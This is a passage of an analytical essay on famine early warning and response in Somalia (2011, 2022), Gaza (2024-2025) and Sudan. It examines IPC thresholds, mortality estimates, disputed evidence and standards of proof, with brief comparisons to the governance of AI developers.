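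The appeal stayed flat for a similar reason. Agencies had assessed needs in September 2010, before the rains failed, and reopening the appeal would have meant renegotiating everyone's plans. They also doubted that donors would pay. One interviewee said that a new appeal when the old one was only 35 per cent funded "would have looked ridiculous". ENN adds that the agencies based their requests partly on what they could deliver in Somalia, rather than on what it would take to avert disaster. Anyone who used the appeal to measure need would therefore have seen no sign that the crisis was getting worse.

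### Five conditions for a timely response

Seal and Bailey argue that agencies can respond to a famine warning in time only if five conditions hold, and that southern Somalia fell short on all five, so better incentives alone would not have been enough.

| Condition | What it requires | What happened in southern Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The agency or its partners are in the area | WFP left in January 2010, after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food |
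| Access | The warring parties let the agency reach people in need | Al-Shabaab banned WFP soon after it left, and banned 16 more organisations in November 2011, during the famine |
| Funding | Enough money arrives in time | Aid to the area fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support |
| Capacity | The agency can deliver as much help as people need | Most agencies struggled to keep enough staff and supplies, and ran projects remotely from Nairobi |
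| Legal protection | Staff can work without fear of prosecution | US counter-terrorism law exposed aid workers to prison if their aid reached al-Shabaab |

US executive orders made financial transactions with al-Shabaab a crime. A separate law against giving terrorist organisations "material support" carried sentences of up to 15 years. Armed groups in the area demanded payment for security, so an agency could break the law by paying to get its lorries through. Donors that did provide money required checks against diversion, which raised costs and delayed the start of work.

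The failures reinforced one another. Seal and Bailey think that donors' concern about diverted food almost certainly contributed to WFP's departure, and that agencies' ties to Western donors made al-Shabaab more likely to expel them. The UN was hardly neutral, since it had both a political and a humanitarian role in Somalia and had links to the forces fighting al-Shabaab. Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and several Islamic charities worked largely outside the UN's coordination system and kept some access throughout.

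Al-Shabaab bears much of the responsibility. Besides banning agencies, it reportedly stopped people from leaving the worst areas and taxed their crops. Brookings' *Famine in Somalia Once Again* notes that the group also denied there was a famine.

### Bad incentives or a political choice

These facts support two explanations of the delay. Officials may have wanted to prevent a famine but worked in organisations that rewarded waiting. Or governments may have understood the danger but put the fight against al-Shabaab first.

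The wider drought provides evidence for the first. Kenya and Ethiopia were allies of the West, yet large-scale help came late there too. Charities with no foreign policy to protect were also slow. Oxfam and Save the Children had small programmes running by December 2010, but according to ENN they made the crisis a corporate priority only around the end of June 2011. *A dangerous delay* (Hillier and Dempsey, 2012), a report by the two charities, urged everyone involved, including the charities themselves, to stop waiting for certainty.

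Officials' incentives do not explain why aid to southern Somalia had halved. Fear of a false alarm gives officials a reason not to increase spending, but the cuts began well before the first warning. Incentives also do not explain why donors responded slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000 and much faster in 2003, since the incentives facing individual officials had presumably changed little in three years. Bailey attributes the change to Ethiopia's new importance as a partner in the "war on terror" after September 2001.

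Evaluators for the IASC, the coordinating committee of the main international aid agencies, concluded that aid in 2011 reached most people in time in Ethiopia and Kenya but failed to prevent famine in Somalia. War had left Somalis more vulnerable, so aid policy cannot explain the whole difference. But Feinstein International Center's *The Somalia Famine of 2011-2012* likewise attributes the failed response to counter-terrorism law taking priority over humanitarian concerns.

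A more serious charge is that donors deliberately withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab. Bailey calls this "more troubling but unproven", and the published evidence does not settle it. The evidence does show that Western governments, above all the United States, had a policy that made famine more likely and kept to it through months of warnings. The United States relaxed some of its restrictions after famine was declared, by which time Bailey thinks publicity had made inaction politically damaging. Incentives probably explain much of the delay across the region, while the war and counter-terrorism policy explain why the delay was so much deadlier in Somalia.

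### What a pre-agreed trigger could have changed

Seal and Bailey suggest releasing money on pre-agreed warning triggers. No such trigger existed for Somalia in 2011, so we can only infer what effect one would have had. It would have helped most with officials' incentives, because an official who pays when a rule requires it has less to fear if the rains turn out well. The rule could also have named the person who must act, and agencies would not have had to guess what donors might accept.

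The trigger would have had to come early, because agencies working with herders in the region typically needed three to five months to start a project. FSNAU reported crop failure on 26 January, nearly six months before the declaration. The March alert came about four months before it, and the report of poor April rains came 75 days before it, which was too late for these agencies. Only the January report would have given even the slowest of them enough time. Acting on it would have meant spending money before anyone knew how the next rains would turn out, though in March FEWS NET expected the crisis to last until at least May or June even if those rains were average. Agencies could have waited longer if they had done the routine start-up work in advance, which the same research found could cut the delay to weeks or days.

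Bailey's later study reports that some analysts think the famine may have been unavoidable without better humanitarian access, however early donors had paid. But some organisations stayed in al-Shabaab's territory, and others expanded their work quickly after famine was declared, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Earlier funding would probably have saved many lives, even if aid could not have reached everyone.

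A trigger would have done much less to change the political choice. It could not have lifted al-Shabaab's bans. In principle the United States could have promised to suspend its restrictions once a warning reached a set level, but it would have had to make that promise while tightening them. An AI developer or government might be similarly unwilling to commit to a pause if it believed a rival would keep going.

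Turkana shows that political support matters even after a plan is in place. The district had a drought plan with prepared responses, and in 1990-91 officials acted on worsening environmental conditions alone, before people's health declined. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues note that the same system worked less well in 1992, when the political climate was less favourable. To reduce this dependence, Seal and Bailey propose that donors pay regularly into a shared fund and let agencies allocate the money according to need. With such a fund, agencies in Somalia could have acted early without waiting for each donor, but aid workers spending the money in al-Shabaab's territory would still have risked prosecution.

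## Somalia 2022: mass deaths below the famine threshold

In September 2022 the IPC projected famine in Bay, one of the regions of southern Somalia hit hardest in 2011. This time donors sent much more aid before the end of the year, and analysts never classified a famine. The drought still killed tens of thousands of Somalis in 2022, most of them outside the areas the projection covered.

### The projection and its conditions

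The projection covered three populations: rural people in Baidoa district, rural people in Burhakaba district, and people who had recently fled to camps around the town of Baidoa. Somalia's working group placed all three in Phase 4 in August and projected Phase 5 for October to December. The IPC Famine Review Committee endorsed this on 5 September in *Somalia* (2022). It expected conditions to cross the famine thresholds during those three months, probably near the end, and to stay past them until at least March 2023.

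*Famine projected in Somalia as widespread areas of eastern Horn face extreme need* (Button, 2022) described the Somalia projection as the IPC's first projection of a famine when none had already been declared. The projection for Greater Baggari, in South Sudan, in December 2017 may be an earlier example.

Button describes the condition as aid stopping in November and December for lack of funds, but the committee assumed a steep cut. In Baidoa, agencies planned to reach 535,000 people (62 per cent of the population) with food aid in October, but only 108,000 (13 per cent) in December. In Burhakaba, they expected coverage to fall from 64 to 6 per cent.

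Surveys in July had found almost nobody in Phase 5, so the committee relied mainly on leading indicators. Forecasters gave a 65 per cent chance that the next rains would be the fifth in a row to fail. Two failures had been enough to cause famine in 2011. Wages and livestock bought almost as little food as they had that year, when deaths followed the fall in purchasing power by about five months. About 87,000 people had arrived in Baidoa in August alone, and more than 85 per cent of children in the camps had no measles vaccination. Agencies had nearly doubled the number of people they fed in Baidoa between April and July, yet conditions had kept getting worse.

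One committee member dissented on the camps, agreeing that hunger and child malnutrition there would probably pass the famine thresholds, but not that the death rate would. In July the rate was 1.1 per 10,000 people a day, so it would have had to almost double to reach the threshold of 2. A severe cholera outbreak had raised the July rate but was now subsiding, and people in the camps had better access to clinics and clean water than people in the countryside. The dissenter thought such a rise implausible without a deadly new outbreak. The majority expected new arrivals to overwhelm the camps' clinics and water supply.

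### What happened instead

A second report by the IPC Famine Review Committee, *Somalia* (2022), dated 2 December, compared the assumptions with what had happened. Agencies had expanded aid instead of cutting it. The rains were poor, but better than forecasters had predicted, and most prices had stopped rising. Only the fear of epidemics was fully justified, because measles had killed many people. The committee kept all three populations in Phase 4.

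The table shows the survey results on either side of the projection.

| | Famine threshold | Rural, July | Rural, October | Camps, July | Camps, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children acutely malnourished | 30% | 24.9% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Deaths per 10,000 people a day | 2 | 1.69 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.84 |
| Deaths per 10,000 under-fives a day | 4 | 3.72 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 4.86 |

The dissenter was narrowly right about the camps. The October estimate was 1.84, with a margin of error from 1.24 to 2.73, so the true rate may have been above the famine threshold of 2. The dissenter had set aside the possibility of a deadly new outbreak, but one occurred, and families attributed 60 per cent of the deaths to measles. In the countryside, where the committee had been unanimous, the death rate fell. Migration may explain part of this contrast. The survey asked about the previous 60 days,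 so some of the deaths reported in the camps had probably happened at home or on the road.

The death rate among young children in the camps was above the famine threshold. FEWS NET's *As deaths continue to accumulate despite assistance* (2022) reported the same for camps in Mogadishu. The committee still rated overall mortality as Phase 4, and malnutrition was well below 30 per cent.

Funding for Somalia more than doubled in 2022, to over $2.3 billion, according to *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia* (Steets, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2025). The projection probably helped, but it cannot explain the whole increase, because food aid was already growing in the spring and the main aid agencies had begun an emergency scale-up in August. The evaluators judged that the early warning was good but the extra money came late. Water and sanitation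 aid lagged furthest behind, growing substantially only in the last quarter of the year, although cholera had been spreading since the spring.

No rule had tied any of this money to a projection. In September the committee had urged agencies to choose and fund actions in advance and link them to the monitoring, in effect asking for triggers.

### How many people died

*From insight to action* (2023), by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), UNICEF and WHO, gives the best-known death toll. LSHTM modellers estimated that the drought caused 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, 21,800 of them among children under five.

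They used a method similar to Checchi and Robinson's for 2011, fitting a model to 238 household surveys. They treated the death rate in 2015 and 2016, before the previous drought, as normal. The estimate drops to 24,200 if the baseline is 2019 to 2021 instead.

The researchers have since revised the figure. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses 496 surveys and a new reconstruction of the population to estimate 36,200 excess deaths in 2022, including 24,000 young children. The range is wide, from 1,700 to 61,600. From January 2022 to June 2024, the paper estimates 71,100 excess deaths, with a range of 28,200 to 125,100. Using a baseline from 2020 raises this total to 104,700, whereas the later baseline had lowered the original estimate for 2022. Tens of thousands of deaths in 2022 is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the exact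 figure is uncertain.

Children's share of the deaths is even less certain over the longer period. UNICEF's *From insight to action*, a later summary in the same series, put it at 41 per cent of the 71,100 deaths, while Ouchtar and colleagues put it at 91 per cent. Ouchtar and colleagues modelled child deaths and total deaths separately, so the two estimates need not be consistent. For the first half of 2024, they estimate 10,100 excess deaths among young children but 3,600 fewer deaths than normal in the whole population. For 2022 alone, the two studies are closer, at about half and two-thirds.

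Most of the deaths in 2022 occurred in the large populations that spent months in Phases 3 and 4, according to LSHTM, UNICEF and WHO. The national death rate rose only slightly over the year, from 0.33 to 0.38 per 10,000 people a day. Somalia has about 17 million people, so 43,000 extra deaths in a year add only about 0.07 to that rate.

### Why the death rate lags

Thousands more people than normal can die without the death rate reaching the famine threshold of 2 per 10,000 people a day. For example, in a population of 500,000, that threshold equals 100 deaths a day. At a normal rate of 0.5, 25 people would die each day. If the rate rose to 1.5, 75 people would die each day, which adds up to 4,500 extra deaths over 90 days.

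A long crisis can also kill more people than a shorter, more severe one. In the same population, a rate of 1.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day for six months causes about 9,000 extra deaths, as many as a rate of 2.5 for three months, but only the shorter crisis could count as a famine. In September 2022, the IPC Famine Review Committee warned that a "not quite famine" could kill as many people as the 2011 famine, because twice as many people were affected and the crisis would probably last longer. The estimated death toll up to June 2024 was just over a quarter of the 2011 figure.

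Surveys add more delay, because they ask families about deaths over the past two or three months and report the average. Suppose the death rate in the example starts at 0.5 and rises steadily by 0.5 every 30 days. It reaches 2 on day 90, after about 3,400 extra deaths, but a survey covering those 90 days would give an average of only 1.25. The 90-day average does not reach 2 until day 135. By then the true rate is 2.75 and about 7,600 extra people have died. The analysts and the review committee then need several more weeks.

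Waiting for the death rate to rise is therefore a poor way to decide when to act. Ouchtar and colleagues found that deaths in Somalia tracked a combined index of risk factors, lagging it by a few months. They recommend using data on displacement, disease, malnutrition and markets to infer the risk of death before it appears in the death rate.

### When a warning works

A famine warning that prompts enough aid to prevent the famine looks like a false alarm. Hope Michelson, who led the study of IPC undercounting, told UC Santa Barbara that if assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong". A forecaster judged only by whether famines follow its warnings would do best by warning too late to prevent them.

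Stating a forecast's conditions partly solves this problem. The committee had forecast famine if aid fell steeply, the rains failed, prices stayed high and disease remained a threat. Since aid rose instead, the absence of famine does not refute the forecast. Anyone can also check the assumptions one by one, as the committee did in December.

But this does not show that the forecast was right, because rain and prices also turned out better than the committee had assumed. Nobody can say for certain that a cut in aid would have caused a famine. The causes are hard to separate. FSNAU's *Large scale, multi-sectoral assistance will likely avert Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2023) reported that cash aid had probably helped farmers buy seed, which improved harvests and helped bring grain prices down. *Somali Capacities to Respond to Crisis are Changing*, by Hailey, Mosel and colleagues, adds that Somali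 society had changed greatly since the earlier crises.

Steets and colleagues state that without the extra aid, tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands, more people would have died. But they also say that measuring the effect of aid on deaths was beyond the scope of their evaluation, so the upper end of that claim has little support. There is some direct evidence that aid helped. In October, 24.4 per cent of children who had arrived in the Baidoa camps within the past four months were acutely malnourished, compared with 19.5 per cent of those who had been there longer. This difference is consistent with aid working, but it is within the surveys' margin of error.

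Conditions can also give forecasters an excuse, because when a predicted famine does not occur, they can usually point to a condition that was not met. The best protection is to quantify the conditions beforehand. In December 2022 the working group again projected famine, for April to June 2023. The IPC Famine Review Committee found the outlook too uncertain to endorse the projection, but said the group could publish it if it stated and quantified its assumptions. FEWS NET accordingly explained that the projection assumed the number of people receiving food aid would fall 60 to 80 per cent by April. By the end of February, analysts had withdrawn the projection, citing better rain, cheaper grain, vaccination and continued aid, so a donor who read only the headlines would have seen two false alarms in six months.

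FEWS NET also rated the areas "Phase 4!", where the exclamation mark means that they would be in famine without food aid. The rating describes the present rather than the future, so donors can see what their aid is preventing while they can still decide whether to continue it.

An AI developer that held back a model after an alarming test would probably face the same problem. If no attack followed, critics could say the test had been wrong, and the developer could not show what would have happened if it had released the model.

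### Whether to say "famine"

Some aid workers thought that Somalia got less attention because no famine was declared. In Jerving's *Somali official* (2022), an article for the news site Devex, Ahmed Khalif of Action Against Hunger said that funds often arrive months after they are needed, so declarations are necessary to bring in more. The jump in donations after the 2011 declaration supports his view. On 13 December 2022, the UN's $2.27 billion appeal was still more than $1 billion short, according to UN News' *Somalia*. The higher total that Steets and colleagues give probably includes later payments and money from outside the appeal.

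An anonymous aid worker told Jerving that the human impact is the same whether one child in four is malnourished or one in three, though only one in three meets the definition of famine. The worker saw the shift from "risk of famine" to "famine likely" as an attempt to convey this. But the IPC uses those phrases for different findings, and using them for emphasis would make it harder for donors to notice when the analysis had changed.

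The Somali government had other reasons for caution. Adam Aw Hirsi, a minister of state, told Jerving that a "blanket" declaration could mislead donors about where the worst hunger was, scare off investors and disrupt long-term projects. Some of these concerns reflect the government's interests rather than the evidence. But his concern about misleading donors was reasonable, since the projection covered only parts of two districts and the camps around one town.

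The stronger argument for not declaring a famine is that the evidence did not meet the definition. Many donors already suspected the IPC of exaggerating, and a declaration that its own surveys contradicted would have made the next one easier to dismiss. The September projection still put "famine" in the headlines while there was time to act. Funding then rose far above its 2021 level, which suggests that the lack of a declaration did not greatly reduce attention, although a declaration might have brought the money sooner.

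The greater danger was that people would read the absence of a declaration as a sign "that all is well", which FEWS NET's *Death Toll Rises Despite No Official Famine Declaration in Somalia* warned against. In September the IPC Famine Review Committee had asked decision-makers to respond as seriously to long periods in Phases 3 and 4 as to famine. If donors did so, analysts could keep a strict definition of famine with little harm to the people below the threshold.

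## Gaza 2024-2025: disputed evidence

In Somalia, survey teams had measured current conditions, so analysts disagreed mostly about what would happen next. In Gaza, nobody carried out a representative survey of child malnutrition between the start of the war in October 2023 and August 2025. Analysts had to rely on phone interviews, screening programmes and incomplete death records. Israel's government, which controlled the crossings into the territory, rejected their conclusions.

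The Famine Review Committee says it reviewed Gaza five times in this period, more often than any other crisis. It did not classify a current famine until the fifth review.

### From imminent famine to a classification

On 18 March 2024, the committee projected that famine would begin by the end of May in the two northern governorates, North Gaza and Gaza, which includes Gaza City. It judged that hunger there had already passed the famine threshold and that child malnutrition probably had too.

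FEWS NET went further and concluded that there was reasonable evidence of famine in the north in April. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) did not find this plausible. FEWS NET had estimated that aid supplied 59 to 63 per cent of the calories people needed that month, but it had left out food that traders and private contractors brought in. The committee's range including that food was 75 to 109 per cent, and a more generous estimate reached 157 per cent. Much of this food was probably too expensive for the poorest, but FEWS NET had in effect assumed that nobody could get any of it. It had also used household surveys from two months earlier, when supplies were close to their lowest, and inferred malnutrition and deaths from them.

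The committee did not rule out famine. In *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2024), it cited a lack of up-to-date data and asked the warring parties to allow field surveys in the north. FEWS NET published its analysis, *Gaza Strip Targeted Analysis* (2024), under a softer headline that famine was "possible". In August, FEWS NET (2024) dropped that label because growing evidence showed that neither the north nor the south was passing the famine thresholds.

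On 25 June, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) reported that the famine it had projected in March was not occurring. More food had reached the north than it had assumed, and agencies had expanded nutrition, water and health services. It accepted the Phase 4 classification for the whole territory, with a high risk of famine.

The next dispute was about North Gaza, where Israeli forces began a large operation in October 2024 and severely restricted food. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza if Food* (2024) estimated in November that 75,000 to 95,000 people remained there. In a second alert on 23 December, FEWS NET judged it "highly likely" that hunger and malnutrition had passed the famine thresholds, according to Common Dreams. It expected deaths to follow between January and March if the blockade continued (quoted in Israel Hayom, 2024).

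Jacob Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the alert irresponsible. The Palestine Chronicle (2024) reported his estimate that only 7,000 to 15,000 civilians remained, far fewer than FEWS NET had assumed. This was a serious objection, because the same number of lorryloads feeds a small population much better than a large one, and an area needs about 10,000 people to qualify for a famine classification. FEWS NET then withdrew the alert. A spokesperson for USAID, which funded FEWS NET, told Jewish Insider (2024) that the reason was inaccurate population data. According to *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Associated Press, 2024), US officials said the United States had asked for the retraction.

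Both accounts may be true. But FEWS NET could have corrected the population figure and published a revised alert. Because it removed the whole alert after a public rebuke from the government that funded it, outsiders could not tell whether it was correcting an error or yielding to political pressure. A ceasefire began on 19 January 2025, so the forecast was never tested.

The ceasefire ended on 18 March. No food entered Gaza between 2 March and 19 May, and too little entered in the next two months. On 22 August, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) classified Gaza Governorate as in famine with reasonable evidence. It projected that famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, further south, by the end of September. Five days later, Reuters (2025) reported that Israel had asked the IPC to retract the finding.

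Another ceasefire began in October. Food Security Portal's *While conditions improve, critical levels of food insecurity remain in Gaza* (2025) reported in December that conditions had improved but 1.6 million people were still acutely short of food. That analysis covered the period from mid-October, so it could not show whether famine had spread south in September. According to the Food Security Portal (2026), Gaza remained at risk of famine until April 2026 but was no longer at risk by mid-year.

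*Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), dated 19 December, describes a recurring cycle in which restrictions on supplies increase malnutrition, the IPC raises the alarm, more supplies enter, malnutrition eases, and supplies fall again a few months later. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by Israel's Foreign Ministry and COGAT, the Israeli body that coordinates aid to Gaza, had already argued that supplies often began to rise before the IPC's reports came out. As in Somalia in 2022, nobody can show how much a warning contributed. In Gaza, the warring parties could also change the main conditions the forecast depended on at any time.

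### Arm circumference or weight for height

Surveyors need scales, a height board and trained staff to measure a child's weight for height. They only need a tape to measure arm circumference, and they count a child as malnourished if the upper arm measures less than 12.5 centimetres. Only arm measurements were available for Gaza, so the committee used the 15 per cent threshold instead of the usual 30.

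The Washington Free Beacon's *UN-Backed Famine Watchdog Quietly Changed Standards, Easing Way To Declare Famine* reported that the IPC had lowered its standard for declaring famine. It cited the IPC's earlier Gaza reports, which gave the 30 per cent threshold, and a new one that mentioned 15 per cent in a note below a graphic. After the classification, Israel's Foreign Ministry accused the IPC of twisting its own rules. Alex de Waal, director of the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC that neither the process nor the thresholds had changed (Thomas, *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*).

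The documents support de Waal. The IPC's 2021 manual already allowed arm measurements when analysts had no data on weight for height. The IPC Famine Review Committee had used the 15 per cent threshold in Gaza since March 2024, and only one of its five reviews put malnutrition in Phase 5. In its reply to critics on 30 August, the IPC also cited famines in South Sudan and Sudan as precedents, according to Israel National News. Only the public explanation of the rule had changed, and readers who knew just the 30 per cent figure had reason to be surprised.

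Israel made a stronger case in its second response, on 11 September, arguing that a malnutrition rate of 15 per cent by arm circumference is not equivalent to 30 per cent by weight for height. The committee had justified the equivalence with nine surveys from the Middle East, which Leidman and colleagues had compiled in a 2019 paper. The median rate of malnutrition in those surveys was 2.28 per cent by weight for height and 1.23 per cent by arm circumference. The ratio of these medians is 1.85, which the committee rounded to 1.9. Dividing the 30 per cent famine threshold by this ratio converts it to a threshold by arm circumference.

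| Basis for the ratio | Ratio | Arm threshold equivalent to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Medians of all nine surveys (the committee) | 1.9 | 15.8% |
| Yemen | 1.33 | 22.6% |
| Jordan | 1.28 | 23.4% |
| Iraq | 0.68 | 44.1% |
| Israel's proposed figure | 1.3 | 23.1% |

Israel chose 1.3 because Jordan's ratio is the middle one of the three countries and because many Jordanians are of Palestinian origin.

Israel is right that the 1.9 ratio is a weak basis for the threshold. In December the committee acknowledged that other ways of calculating the ratio can give different results, but it published only the result that supported its threshold. However, the 23 per cent figure comes from the same nine surveys and is no more reliable. The typical survey found about 2 per cent of children malnourished, which is poor evidence of how the measures compare when a fifth or a third are. Israel's examples also show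 how much the ratio varies. In one Yemeni district, 25.6 per cent of children were malnourished as measured by arm circumference, but only 7.6 per cent by weight for height. That ratio would put the equivalent famine threshold for arm circumference above 100 per cent.

COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also quoted a 2018 paper by Bilukha and Leidman, which advised against converting one measure into the other. If that advice is sound, it rules out the 23 per cent figure as well as the 15 per cent one.

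A comparison of 882 surveys from around the world is more informative. By Israel's count, 95 surveys found malnutrition above 15 per cent by arm circumference, but only 15 found it above 30 per cent by weight for height. More than 60 surveys found rates between 14 and 16 per cent by arm circumference, and only four of those exceeded 30 per cent by weight for height. An arm-circumference result slightly above 15 per cent is therefore weak evidence of famine on its own. The committee accepts this in principle, since under the IPC's rules such a result could mean Phase 4 or Phase 5, and analysts must use other evidence to decide. But the committee's August report also treated 15 per cent as the famine threshold for malnutrition, which obscured how much depended on the other evidence.

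According to Israel's response, malnutrition rates based on arm measurements exceeded 20 per cent in every area of South Sudan and Sudan where analysts had classified a famine on that measure. These precedents show that the IPC was using an established method, but not that a rate near 15 per cent had ever been enough to classify a famine.

Israel's comparison with Somalia is partly misleading. Israel cited Somalia's malnutrition and death rates from July 2022, which were higher than those recorded in Gaza, then quoted the committee's refusal to endorse a famine classification. But that refusal concerned the second projection, for 2023, and the committee had used the July figures to endorse the first projection.

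### Whether Gaza passed the threshold

The two sides also disagreed about how many children were malnourished. The committee's charts showed the malnutrition rate in Gaza Governorate passing 15 per cent in July and doubling about every four weeks. Israel pointed out that the data in the report's annex showed no such rise. On 30 August, the committee acknowledged that its charts used a fuller dataset, which it had received on 12 August but not published with the report. Israel calculated a July rate of 12.2 per cent from publicly available screenings of more than 15,700 children. UNICEF's *Devastating rate of child malnutrition in the Gaza Strip in August* (2025) reported rates for Gaza City of 16 per cent in July and 19 per cent in August.

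The committee said in December that aid agencies add to the database almost daily, and that it had sorted the measurements by half-month to detect rapid changes. This could plausibly explain small differences. But 12.2 and 16 per cent fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the committee should have published the data behind its charts from the start. The August figure is better evidence that the rate passed 15 per cent, though it is still below Israel's 23 per cent.

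UNICEF's figures also count against the committee's forecast that over half of the children would be malnourished by the end of September if the trend continued. A rate that doubled every four weeks would have risen from 16 per cent in July to more than 30 per cent in August. More supplies began to enter in early August, which may explain why the trend did not continue.

None of these figures came from a random sample. Israel argued that they overstated malnutrition because clinics and feeding programmes attract malnourished children. The committee acknowledged that risk but concluded that the true rate was probably higher than the figures showed, because it thought other biases lowered them by more. Many of the screened children were receiving supplementary food, and screeners often left out children already in treatment. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody has measured which bias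 was larger.

The evidence on hunger was also mixed. In one July survey of Gaza Governorate, 36 per cent of households reported very severe hunger, well above the 20 per cent needed for famine. Israel noted in its response that a second survey, with the same reliability score, found only 12 per cent. The committee discussed the first survey in its main text and put the second in an annex. It recommended checking whether different organisations had translated the hunger questions into Arabic consistently, since differences in translation might explain some of the gap. Other evidence pointed to extreme hunger; for example, 28 per cent of households had resorted to begging. But the committee should have explained in the main text why it gave the second survey less weight.

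### Inferring deaths from incomplete records

The analysts preparing the August classification could not reach a conclusion about deaths and left the question to the IPC Famine Review Committee. No household survey covered the previous six weeks, when malnutrition had risen fastest. Gaza's Hamas-run Ministry of Health had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition by 15 August, 107 of them children. The latest average was six such deaths a day.

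Israel estimated that a famine in Gaza City alone would mean 100 to 200 deaths a day, which is the threshold rate of two per 10,000 people in a population of 500,000 to one million. If the city had passed the threshold, the ministry was recording at most 6 per cent of the relevant deaths.

The ministry counted deaths that doctors attributed to malnutrition, whereas the famine threshold also covers a malnourished child who dies of diarrhoea. The ministry could also have missed people who died at home, and only half of Gaza's hospitals were even partly working. The committee inferred from these gaps, and from how past famines had developed, that the true death rate had passed the threshold, but it did not estimate the rate.

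There is good evidence that the records were incomplete. A household study covering October 2023 to January 2025 found a death rate about twice the ministry's figure. The committee attributed the difference to unrecovered bodies and to nonviolent deaths that the ministry did not count. But a record that misses half of all deaths is much more complete than one that misses 94 per cent of deaths from hunger and disease.

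Israel cited the same household study as evidence against famine, because it implied only about 8,400 excess nonviolent deaths, almost all among middle-aged and elderly adults. It also cited a survey by Médecins Sans Frontières of its staff and their families, which implied a nonviolent death rate close to the pre-war level. These are good reasons to doubt that Gaza had passed the famine threshold for deaths earlier in the war. They provide little evidence about August 2025, since the first study ended in January and the second in early July. The charity's employees were also probably better off than most people in Gaza.

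The committee went beyond its evidence when it concluded that deaths were rising exponentially. Reported malnutrition deaths jumped in July, but the ministry also began publishing them daily that month, which may account for part of the jump. According to Israel's analysis, the daily average was flat or slightly falling from 20 July to 15 August.

The famine threshold for deaths was also unusually far above Gaza's normal death rate. Israel puts pre-war deaths at up to 6,000 a year, or about 0.08 per 10,000 people a day, which makes the threshold roughly 25 times the normal rate. In Somalia, it was about six times the national rate before the 2022 drought. A young and fairly healthy population can suffer a very large increase in deaths without reaching the threshold, so it is riskier to infer that Gaza had reached it.

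The classification was defensible under the IPC's rules for reasonable evidence. But inferring deaths this way relies heavily on the hunger and malnutrition data, and both had gaps. Gaza Governorate was probably suffering extreme hunger, and many deaths probably went unrecorded, but it is much less certain that the death rate had reached two per 10,000. The evidence grade was meant to convey this doubt, but it soon disappeared from public statements. At the UN Geneva (2025) press briefing on 22 August, a spokesperson described famine as "now confirmed".

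### A fair standard of proof when data are missing

The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were similar to or worse than those in Gaza Governorate, but recommended leaving North Gaza unclassified for lack of evidence. A government can prevent a famine classification by keeping surveyors out if missing data always count against a finding. But if missing data count in favour of one, analysts could classify a famine anywhere they cannot visit, and a government that had done nothing wrong would struggle to disprove it.

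The two sides also disagree about why the data are missing. The committee had been asking for surveys since early 2024, and aid agencies were preparing one when the 2025 ceasefire collapsed. Israel says that the IPC never asked it to admit or coordinate survey teams, and that other researchers interviewed households without its permission. It also asks, fairly, why agencies did not measure a sample of children during three polio vaccination campaigns that reached nearly all of them. But by August 2025 about 86 per cent of Gaza was in military zones or under evacuation orders, so a representative survey would have been very difficult without Israel's cooperation. Sudan's government likewise complained of a lack of field data when it rejected a famine finding in December 2024, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024).

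In many legal systems, a court may infer that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. A similar rule for famine would require less evidence when a party blocks access, but keep the same severity thresholds. The IPC's weaker evidence grade already works roughly this way. To be fair to the accused government, analysts should have to show that they requested access and publish all their data, including surveys that point against famine. The government should be able to overturn the finding by admitting independent surveyors, who would use a measure and threshold that everyone had agreed on beforehand. If the IPC and Israel had agreed on the arm-circumference threshold in 2023, they could not have chosen it knowing the 2025 results.

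AI developers also control much of the evidence about their products, including test results, incident records and access to unreleased models, and have a commercial interest in the conclusion. A regulator could agree on tests and access with developers in advance, and treat a refusal as a reason for caution rather than as a passed test. Developers would have less excuse for refusing than a government at war, because evaluators can usually examine a model without risking their lives.

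The standard of proof should also depend on how the finding will be used. Sending food to people who turn out to be just short of famine does little harm, so aid should require much less proof than a criminal conviction for starving civilians. The committee told governments in June 2024 not to wait for a famine classification before acting. Israel's Foreign Ministry, however, treated the 2025 classification as an accusation. Disputes about guilt can take years to resolve, and food deliveries should not have to wait for them.

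## Sudan: a government rejects the verdict and monitoring shrinks

Israel contested the IPC's findings on Gaza from outside the system. Sudan's government took part in the IPC until December 2024, when it withdrew the day before the IPC published findings of famine in five areas. Analysts continued without the government, but they soon had less information. Aid cuts closed FEWS NET for about five months in 2025 and reduced household surveys in many countries.

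Sudan's army, which runs the government, has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Much of the worst hunger is in Darfur, in the west.

### Famine in Zamzam camp

Zamzam was a camp for displaced people near El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. Fighting drove about 320,000 people from their homes around El Fasher after mid-April 2024. By May at least 150,000 of them had probably reached Zamzam, which grew to more than half a million people within weeks, according to ABC News' *Famine conditions in Sudan's North Darfur are likely to continue through October*.

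FEWS NET and Sudan's IPC working group both analysed the area. Food Security Portal's *Famine Plausible in Parts of Sudan, According to IPC Famine Review Committee* describes how the Famine Review Committee then checked their work. The committee concluded in July that the camp was in famine, and the IPC published the finding on 1 August. Middle East Eye's *Famine persists in displaced camp in Darfur, says global hunger monitor* reports that the committee found malnutrition and deaths above the famine thresholds and graded the evidence as reasonable.

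The malnutrition data were six months old. In Gaza that spring, the committee had faulted FEWS NET for relying on surveys only two months old. The committee probably treated the two cases differently because food supplies in northern Gaza had risen since the surveys, whereas Zamzam had filled with new arrivals and fighting had cut off aid. Zamzam's January figures were therefore more likely to understate the hunger than to exaggerate it.

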